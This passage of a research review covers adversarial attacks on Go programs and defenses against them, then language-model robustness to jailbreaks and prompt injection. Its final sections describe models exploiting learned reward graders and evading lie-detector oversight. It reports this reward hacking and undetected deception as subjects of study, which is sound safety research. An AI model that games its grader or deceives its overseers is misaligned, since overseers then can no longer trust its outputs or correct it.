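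Including its earlier training against KataGo, the adversary used 4.7 times as much compute as the transformer, so its 78% win rate is also not evidence that the attack needs little compute. Most of the imbalance comes from how little training the transformer had. The result shows that an exploit exists and that the program's exploitability is at least 0.28 out of a possible 0.5.

### Mixing convolution with attention

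Ju and colleagues kept convolution and added attention in ResTNet, a network that alternates between convolutional and transformer blocks. On 9×9 boards, they compared several arrangements of six blocks by playing each against four older KataGo networks. A purely convolutional network won 54.6% of its games and a purely transformer one won 39.9%. The best arrangement, which repeated a sequence of two convolutional blocks and one transformer block, won 60.8%. The poor result for transformers alone is unsurprising, since local patterns matter a great deal in Go. It is also consistent with the work of Tseng and colleagues, whose transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network.

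Ju and colleagues trained two ten-block networks, one hybrid and one convolutional, on human games for the full-size board. They then ran two tests with 24 of the games the cyclic adversary had played against KataGo.

In one test, each network predicted who would own the ring's stones at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. A completely wrong prediction has an error of 4, and a prediction of 0, which favors neither player, has an error of 1. The hybrid's average is therefore no better than predicting 0 for every ring, but it was probably right about most rings and badly wrong about the rest. If every prediction were either perfect or completely wrong, the convolutional network would have been wrong in about 65% of cases and the hybrid in about 27%.

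In the other test, the networks played on against the adversary from openings in which the ring had already formed, 30 times for each of the 24 games. The adversary succeeded in 70.44% of the 720 games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the hybrid. The hybrid also predicted ladders better, judging them correctly 80% of the time, compared with 59% for the convolutional network, so attention seems to help with long-range patterns generally.

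Ju and colleagues don't report retraining the adversary against ResTNet, their hybrid network, so the drop to 23.91% doesn't show how often an attacker who adapted to the network would win. The same adversary rarely beat the transformer of Tseng and colleagues until it was trained against it, and KataGo's retrained networks also beat old adversaries but lost to new ones. The ResTNet result is still good evidence that the design changes how a network judges these particular rings.

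### KataGo's networks of 2026

KataGo has since moved to transformers. Its training website lists two strong new networks from spring 2026, both from an outside contributor working with the company ZhiziGo. The March network learned mostly from KataGo's public data with a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. The larger April network began generating self-play games for the main run.

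The first official release to support transformers followed on July 29. The website describes the transformers as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. On August 25, the project announced that self-play would soon switch to them. An update on September 15 reported that training was fast and healthy, but that the transformers were probably weaker than they should be because of problems in training. The developers were trying to fix these problems.

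No one appears to have published a test of these networks against ring positions or newly trained adversaries. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, reported "fewer misreads in complicated fights" after adopting the strongest transformer, but gave no figures and didn't mention rings. The official ratings don't measure this vulnerability either. They come from more than two million games between KataGo networks. The project varies the opponents to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but none of them was trained to exploit the network it is playing.

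The gap exists partly because attackers need software that combines their special tree search with KataGo's code, which keeps changing. Tseng and colleagues left out even the larger convolutional networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024, because supporting them would have taken extra engineering.

The new networks are much stronger than the transformer in the 2024 experiment for the same computation, and they belong to a project that has used ring positions in training since December 2022. If they resist ring attacks, it will therefore be hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from attention. A fair test would be to train a transformer and a convolutional network on the same games and attack each with the same budget.

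### Is self-play the cause?

Since convolution isn't a necessary cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. But self-play isn't necessary either, since the networks that Ju and colleagues trained on human games were also vulnerable. Self-play may matter mainly because it doesn't give an agent an opponent that seeks out rare positions such as rings. Several other training methods are designed to supply such opponents or to get closer to an equilibrium in other ways.

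### Training against a population

The simplest change is to keep many policies and train against all of them. OpenAI's robots already trained this way to a limited extent, by playing against random old versions of their opponents. Adversarial policies still defeated them, presumably because every old version came from the same line of development.

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, build the population more deliberately. Lanctot and colleagues introduced the method in the same 2017 paper that showed how badly agents from separate training runs can play together. It starts with a few policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ and plays them against each other to fill in a table of average scores $u(\pi_i,\pi_j)$. This table is itself a small game, in which each player's only choice is which policy to use. The method picks a mixture of the policies, with weights $\sigma_j$, and then trains a new policy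 to do as well as possible against that mixture:

$$\pi_{n+1} \approx \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \sigma_j\, u(\pi,\pi_j).$$

The new policy joins the population and the process repeats. The choice of weights determines the kind of training. Putting all the weight on the latest policy gives naive self-play, and equal weights give a form of fictitious play. A common choice is the Nash equilibrium of the small game. In rock-paper-scissors, starting from an agent that always plays rock, this choice works as follows:

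| Policies kept | Equilibrium among them | Exploitability | Best response to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | 1 | Paper |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | 1 | Scissors |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | 0 | None |

Naive self-play would replace scissors with rock and repeat the cycle, with an exploitability of 1 at every step. PSRO stops after two additions because it keeps the earlier policies.

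In any finite game, the process reaches an equilibrium if each new policy is an exact best response. In Go, no one can compute an exact best response, and a good approximation is as hard to find as a successful attack. The nine rounds of attack and defense suggest how much compute this might take. Training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, and the last one still beat the final victim. However, a population could contain more varied adversaries than these, which each started from the one before and all attacked rings.

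A policy's starting point can determine which strategies it learns. Tseng and colleagues also started an adversary from the weights of the KataGo network it was attacking. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point other adversaries had made clear progress. A population of strong, sensible Go players might therefore never produce one that builds rings.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy video game StarCraft II, used a population with divided roles, called a league. Its main agents trained to beat everyone. Other agents, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses, either in the current main agents or in the league as a whole. The league kept frozen copies of all of them as future opponents. When a main agent faced these copies, it met the ones that gave it trouble most often. If it beat opponent $j$ with probability $p_j$, one rule chose that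 opponent with a probability proportional to

$$(1-p_j)^k,$$

where a larger $k$ concentrates training on the hardest opponents. An exploiter is very close to an adversarial policy, except that its victim goes on learning. The league therefore builds the attack into ordinary training. It reached StarCraft's top rank, Grandmaster, in 2019, but success against people says little about how a dedicated attacker would do, as KataGo's record shows.

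In 2022, Pavel Czempin and Adam Gleave tested population training as a defense in two small environments. New adversaries needed more training to beat a victim that had trained against a population of opponents, and larger populations gave more protection. This supports the idea that variety helps, but the protection they measured was a delay in the adversary's success, and the environments were far simpler than Go.

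### Methods that aim for equilibrium directly

Counterfactual regret minimization comes from poker research. At every decision point, the program asks how much better each available action would have done than its current strategy. It adds up these differences, called regrets, over many rounds. If $R^t(I,a)$ is the total regret for not having played action $a$ at decision point $I$, the next strategy is

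$$\sigma^{t+1}(I,a) = \frac{\max(R^t(I,a),\,0)}{\sum_b \max(R^t(I,b),\,0)},$$

with an even mix when no regret is positive. Ordinary self-play learns mainly from the moves that the agent chose or searched seriously, whereas this method keeps a running score for every action everywhere. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of all the strategies provably approaches an equilibrium, and the bound on its exploitability shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds.

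In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues applied a faster variant to the simple form of two-player poker, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points. They reduced exploitability to only about a thousandth of a big blind per game, the big blind being the larger of the two forced bets. Programs for larger poker games have beaten top professionals, but they usually solve a simplified version first, and the guarantee covers only that version. Go has far too many positions for a program to keep a score for each.

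DeepNash, which DeepMind built for the board game Stratego, uses neural networks instead of a complete table. In games like rock-paper-scissors, simple learning rules tend to circle around the equilibrium without settling there. DeepNash damps this motion by charging each player for straying from a reference policy. For an action $a$ in state $s$, the player's reward $r$ becomes

$$r - \eta \log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)},$$

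where $\eta$ sets the size of the charge. A matching term for the opponent's actions keeps the game zero-sum. Once play settles, the resulting policy becomes the new reference, and repeating this moves the agent toward an equilibrium of the original game. Tseng and colleagues point out that the method scaled to Stratego, whose game tree is $10^{175}$ times larger than Go's. But a game of that size is also too large for anyone to compute the agent's exploitability exactly.

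PATROL, a 2023 defense for two-player games, also trains agents toward an equilibrium, and it comes with a proof of a minimum level of performance against any adversary. This kind of guarantee protects an actual network only if training has brought the network close to an equilibrium.

Fictitious play and related methods may not beat ordinary self-play in practice. On the small games that Rudolph and colleagues tested, these methods did no better than well-tuned policy-gradient self-play. Much of what they add deals with hidden information and the need to randomize, which Go doesn't involve. The feature most relevant to Go is their search for opponents unlike the agent itself. Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO or DeepNash might discover ring attacks automatically and remove the weakness through training, but they tested neither.

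They also mention a defense that leaves the original training unchanged. A deployed program could keep updating itself while an attacker tried to learn an exploit, or it could monitor for such attempts. Updating would deny the attacker the fixed victim that makes these attacks practical. The defense wouldn't help against someone who could download a copy and train against it in private.

### Why Nim is a different problem

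AlphaZero-style training can also fail without an adversary. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) describes a study in the journal Machine Learning that identified a category of games in which it fails. The researchers' example was Nim, in which two players take turns removing any number of matchsticks from one row of a pyramid. A player with no matchsticks left to take loses.

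Nim has a complete solution. Write the size of each row in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against perfect play; otherwise that player can win. With rows of 1, 3, 5 and 7, the calculation is:

| Row | Fours | Twos | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 2 | 2 | 4 |

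Every count is even, so the first player is in a losing position. If that player takes one match from the row of seven, the units column has three ones and the opponent is in a winning position.

This arithmetic suggests why a network might struggle. If each of the four rows is equally likely to hold any number of matches from zero to seven, and one row is hidden, then exactly one of the eight possible sizes for that row makes the position lost, whatever the other three contain. Seeing those three rows therefore gives no information about who is winning. A network usually improves by finding partial clues that make its guesses a little better, but here it has none until it combines all four rows correctly. In Go, by contrast, part of the board often gives a fair idea of who is ahead.

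KataGo judges ordinary positions extremely well but fails on a shape that almost never arises unless someone creates it. In Nim, the pattern that the network fails to learn decides every position from the first move, so a shortage of examples can't explain the failure. An opponent in Nim also doesn't need to train against a particular victim, because the same rule beats any player who makes a mistake. Adding exploiters to the training would supply more lost games, but the network would still have to work out the rule from their results.

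## How far do the findings carry over to other learned systems?

The attacks on the robots and KataGo took place in contests, where an adversary wins if its victim fails. Many learned systems instead cooperate with other agents, or share a road or a market with agents that have separate goals. Researchers have adapted the attack to some of these settings, but they first had to redefine it for cooperative games.

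### When the players share a goal

In a fully cooperative game, all players receive the same reward. An adversary that tries only to lower the victim's reward can block the shared task or refuse to help. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-sabotage. Self-sabotage reveals nothing about the victim, because no agent could do well with such a partner.

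A small game adapted from their paper shows the problem. The victim chooses A or B, its partner chooses C, D or E, and both receive the reward in the table:

| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim plays A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Victim plays B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An ordinary adversary plays E every time, and the victim can't learn anything useful from it. Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the adversary to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one possible partner. If $U(\nu,\alpha)$ is the average reward of victim $\nu$ with adversary $\alpha$, the adversary's task becomes

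$$\min_{\alpha} U(\nu,\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha \in \text{BR}(\nu') \text{ for some } \nu',$$

where $\text{BR}(\nu')$ is the set of best responses to a partner $\nu'$.

This constraint rules out E, which is never a best response. If the victim always plays A, the adversary can still choose D, because D is the best response to a partner who plays B. The victim then has a reason to play B more often. The process settles only when the victim plays A and B half the time each, which earns 0.5 with any rational partner. In a zero-sum game, the constraint changes nothing, because the policy that hurts the victim most is already a best response to the victim.

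Rational Policy Gradient, their training method, enforces the constraint indirectly. The adversary trains with a separate partner, called a manipulator, and learns only to score well with that partner. The manipulator is trained towards the hostile goal. Its updates take into account how its play will affect what the adversary learns, so it steers the adversary towards habits that will work badly with the victim. The researchers discard the manipulator after training.

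They tested the method in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. In one small kitchen, an agent trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with the adversary. The victim's strategy depended on both cooks moving clockwise around the kitchen. The adversary moved counterclockwise, which is sensible with a partner that does the same, but when it met the victim, each waited for the other to get out of the way.

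Such clashes aren't inevitable in this kitchen. When Lauffer and colleagues used their method to train pairs of agents to be as different as possible, the agents still scored 240 with each other. Agents trained with two earlier methods for producing variety scored about 1 and 2 there, but only because they stood in front of the plate dispenser and blocked their partners.

The team also attacked agents in a game where two players are rewarded for collecting coins of the same colour but can't see each other's position. A self-play agent scored 0.98 in training and 0.96 against one version of the attack. Another version, which searched for partners with whom the victim scored far below what it could have, reduced the score to 0.16. Here too, a failed attack was poor evidence of robustness. Agents trained against rational adversaries scored between 0.72 and 0.88 under both attacks.

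These results show that self-play can leave an agent dependent on its partner's habits, as Lanctot and colleagues also found. They don't reproduce the most surprising feature of the Go results, an adversary that is a bad player by every ordinary standard, because a rational adversary must be a good partner for someone.

### Bystanders and missing moves

An attacker can share the victim's surroundings without being its opponent or partner. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained neutral agents that have no part in the victim's task. They tested these agents in battles from the strategy game StarCraft II and in a driving simulator, with the victims' policies frozen.

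The attacker doesn't know the victim's reward, so Peng and colleagues built one from two ways in which victims commonly fail, by suffering damage and by being delayed. The attacker also sees only part of the game. A network with memory therefore estimates a reward $\hat r_t$ for each step from what the attacker can see. It learns by minimizing

$$\Big(R-\sum_t \hat r_t\Big)^2,$$

where $R$ is a score based on whether the victim completed its task. The attacker thus gets guidance during the game even though it learns the outcome only at the end.

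The table gives the victims' success rates:

| Victim's task | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| One large walker against 30 small creatures | 100% | 10% |
| Eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed team of ten against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Highway driving | 100% | 12% |
| Crossing an intersection | 72% | 28% |

An attacker therefore doesn't have to take part in a contest to make an agent lose it. But the driving results are less surprising than they look, because the intersection had three attacking cars, one victim and only two other vehicles. Three hostile cars might stop almost any driver by getting in the way. The tests with masked robots could distinguish obstruction from confusion, but success rates alone can't.

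Retraining worked less well here than it had for the robot runner. On one StarCraft map, it raised the victims' success rate under attack from 0% to 80% but lowered their success rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. With PATROL, the defense that trains agents toward an equilibrium, the single marine won 82% of its games under attack, but this win rate fell to 38% when Peng and colleagues changed the number of attackers and retrained them.

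In Kujur (2026), *When Actions Disappear*, the attacker controls the environment and removes some of the victim's legal actions before the victim chooses, always leaving at least one. The removed actions could represent a broken motor or a function withdrawn by a software service. The victim keeps learning by self-play during the attack, with no information about the interference. The attacker updates its choice of which actions to remove after every 500 games.

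If the attacker leaves only action $a_f$ in situation $h$, where the best action was $a^*$, the cost to the victim is roughly

$$\rho(h)\,[\,Q(h,a^*)-Q(h,a_f)\,],$$

where $\rho(h)$ is the chance of reaching the situation and $Q$ is the expected result of an action. The attacker gains most by removing good moves from situations that come up often and matter a lot.

Kujur tested the effect of removing some of the victim's available actions in poker games where the victim could face between 6 and 5,531 distinct situations. In the largest game, the victim lost 0.09 a hand with no actions removed, 0.63 when actions were removed at random, and 3.00 when the attacker chose which to remove. The last loss was 4.8 times the loss from random removal, compared with 2.2 times in a game with about 50 situations. Further training under a fixed set of restrictions did not help the victim recover, and a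 neural form of fictitious play also did badly.

This attack is only loosely related to an adversarial policy, because even a perfect player would do worse if an attacker took away its best moves. The losses therefore show how much the agent depends on those moves, not that it misjudged anything, whereas KataGo had a winning move available and didn't play it.

### The argument from Go

Tseng and colleagues regard Go as an unusually favourable setting for making a system robust. The programs play far better than people, and an attacker can choose only from a limited set of legal moves. Go is itself adversarial, so learning to resist attacks need not conflict with learning to play well, as it can in image classification. The team also had a specific weakness to fix, one that people can easily explain to a novice. They argue that if programs remain exploitable under these conditions, systems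 with more open-ended tasks will probably be harder to secure.

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023), a post from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, concludes more narrowly that systems don't necessarily outgrow such mistakes as they become more capable, although many people had expected them to. KataGo is a counterexample, and one is enough to refute the idea that capability guarantees robustness. The prediction about broader systems is less certain, because it depends on whether Go really is an easy case.

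Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses, hoping that Go programs built with security in mind would resist attacks better than the original programs, which were not designed to withstand them. New adversaries overcame all three. The experiments show that straightforward defenses are not enough, but they don't rule out that a different design could work.

The experiments also let the attacker train for months of computing time against a victim that never changed, whereas a human player who kept losing to the same trick would adapt. Released networks normally stay fixed too, so an attacker could train against them in the same way. This would be harder against a system that runs only on its developer's servers, where the developer can watch for repeated attempts, although an attacker might practise on a similar system first.

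Go itself may be unusual. *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's summary of the defense experiments, lists the game's strategic dynamics, alongside self-play, as a possible cause of the vulnerability. The safety of a large group can depend on stones all over the board, and losing the group can immediately decide the game. Similar blind spots might do much less damage in a system that can correct its mistakes one at a time.

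However, the gift attack doesn't involve a ring, and the robots fell over in games that have nothing like Go's fights between groups. In each case, the network handled familiar situations well and the attacker could create unfamiliar ones. The same is true of many other learned systems, so we can reasonably expect them to have weaknesses too, but we can't tell from the Go results how severe those will be or how hard to repair.

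People also have blind spots, but no one can stop a person from learning and play a million games against them to find out how many. The comparison between humans and networks is therefore incomplete. But Tseng and colleagues ask only for human-level robustness, not a program without weaknesses, and KataGo fails to meet that standard. A network's weakness also exists in every copy of it, so one successful attack can work against all of them.

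### Does scale make language models robust?

Language models provide evidence from a very different kind of system. In a jailbreak, an attacker tries to make the model ignore its safeguards, and in a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. These models have become much more capable, so if capability brought robustness, newer ones should resist both attacks better.

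Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), mostly on simple classification tasks. Without special training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On the task of judging whether a film review was positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion parameters. On spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million.

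Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute overall because each example took more to process. They also resisted the attack better when it changed slightly, but no model resisted it reliably when it changed a lot.

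To compare attack with defense, the team measured how much compute $A$ an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time after the defender had spent $D$ on adversarial training. The relationship was roughly

$$A \propto D^{s}, \qquad s<1.$$

If $s$ were one half, for example, an attacker would need only about 41% more compute each time the defender's compute doubled. Attackers had this advantage at every model size tested, but it shrank as models grew. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it.

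Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed some of these data and found that the compute needed to bring attack success below 10% grew in proportion to $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is model size. A model ten times larger would need about four times as much. Defending a larger model therefore takes more compute in total, but less relative to its original training, for which compute grows faster. The result is encouraging, though it comes from small classifiers and Canale doesn't extend it to the leading assistants.

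Evidence from those assistants suggests that capability alone does little to protect them from attack. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between a model's score on difficult science questions and the attackers' success rate was −0.31, which with only 13 models could easily be due to chance.

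Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable models, at rates of 1.3%, 1.0% and 0.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, which come from different companies, had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

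Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found much the same with jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies gave an $R^2$ of 0.097 between capability and resistance, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. His team needed about 30 minutes to break some providers' latest models and about five hours for others. Davies attributes improvements mainly to the effort developers put into safeguards.

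*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found a similar result for smaller models. It compared three sizes of one model, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and found that the benefit of size depended on the type of attack.

Extra thinking may also have limits like those of KataGo's search. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested models that take both images and text, and found that more compute at answer time helps most if training has already made the model somewhat robust. Models without that training gained little or nothing.

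### Do defenses survive attackers who adapt?

A retrained Go program usually beat the old adversary and lost to a new one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when it re-examined 12 published defenses for language models. The original papers mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks tailored to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

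The two sets of results are strongly alike in showing that success against a fixed attack is weak evidence of security. They don't show that the underlying mistakes are alike, since the Go programs misjudge a particular kind of position, while the published defenses worked in several different ways.

Better results come from training attack and defense together. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained one language model to attack and another to resist it, with both learning throughout. Four adaptive attacks succeeded between 45% and 62% of the time against the original model, and between 7% and 25% of the time after this training. But three of the attacks were established general methods, and Nasr and colleagues warn that such methods can miss weaknesses that an attacker would find by studying the specific defense.

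A model can also lose robustness from one version to the next. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Claude Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1. The rise may be partly because Fable 5.1 was more willing to answer. It answered 76% of a matched set of adversarial prompts, compared with 56% for Fable 5, and adjusting for this brought the two models' results against one strong adaptive attack much closer together. Fixed attacks succeeded far less often than adaptive ones, so a test with only fixed attacks would have made all three models look safer.

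Success rates also depend on how often the attacker can try. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) found that prompt injections were succeeding less often, yet sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in ten is

$$1-(1-p)^{10}.$$

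This reaches one half when $p$ is about 6.7%. At the competition's extremes of 0.5% and 8.5%, it would be about 5% and 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures, but the calculation shows why a system can be exposed even when each attempt has a low chance of success.

The evidence that developers have made systems harder to attack is stronger for language models than for Go programs. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that experts needed 40 times as long to find jailbreaks for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. The institute still found jailbreaks that worked across a range of harmful requests in every system it tested. Davies has seen much less progress where attackers can change a model's weights directly, because they can remove its safeguards.

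### Training a model against a learned grader

Adversarial weaknesses could matter even when no outsider is attacking. Developers often train one model with scores from another, called a reward model, which has learned to predict what people would approve of. Some proposals also use a learned overseer to check a more capable system's work. In both cases, training rewards the model for any output that scores well, even if the high score is a mistake.

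Suppose that $r(x)$ is the true quality of an answer $x$ and $\hat r(x)$ is the grader's score. The model learns to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r(x)] = \mathbb{E}[r(x)] + \mathbb{E}[\hat r(x)-r(x)].$$

A model trained to raise its score from a grader can do so by improving its answers or by finding answers that the grader overrates. If the grader stays fixed, the model is in the same position as the adversary in the Go experiments, and the grader is in KataGo's. The model doesn't need to intend to deceive the grader, just as the adversary had no such intention and its training favoured whatever won.

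High average accuracy gives a grader limited protection against exploitation. A grader might judge 999 answers in 1,000 correctly and mistakenly give the other one full marks. Someone checking a random sample of its grades would rarely notice, but a model that tries many answers and learns from the highest scores may come to produce that kind of wrongly graded answer all the time.

The analogy isn't exact. Better answers normally earn higher scores, so the model can often raise its score without exploiting the grader's errors, and developers can retrain the grader when they notice a problem. But the Go experiments suggest that retraining may fix only the errors someone has already found.

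CHAI's post warns that a main system can earn a higher rating by exploiting its "helper AI" than by doing the task. It proposes research on fault-tolerant methods, which would still work when the helper makes mistakes. The Go experiments support this concern only by analogy, because they measured attacks on players and didn't involve training a model on a separate task with a learned grader.

Canale reviews other research that measured this problem directly. More capable agents often exploited badly specified rewards, earning a higher measured reward but a lower true one than weaker agents did. Training too hard against learned reward models caused similar losses in true reward, which followed smooth curves. Larger reward models gave better true results, while the size of the model being trained had little effect across the two sizes tested. These studies document the problem well, but they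 don't show that it always gets worse as the trained model grows.

Results for oversight are also mixed. In the studies Canale reviews, overseers succeeded less often as the capability gap between them and the system they supervised grew. But in one experiment that trained models with a lie detector supervising them, undetected deception fell from 34% in a 1-billion-parameter model to 14% in a 405-billion-parameter model when the detector caught 99% of lies. The trend held only for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies, and it was sensitive to differences between the detector's training data and the situations in which it was later used.
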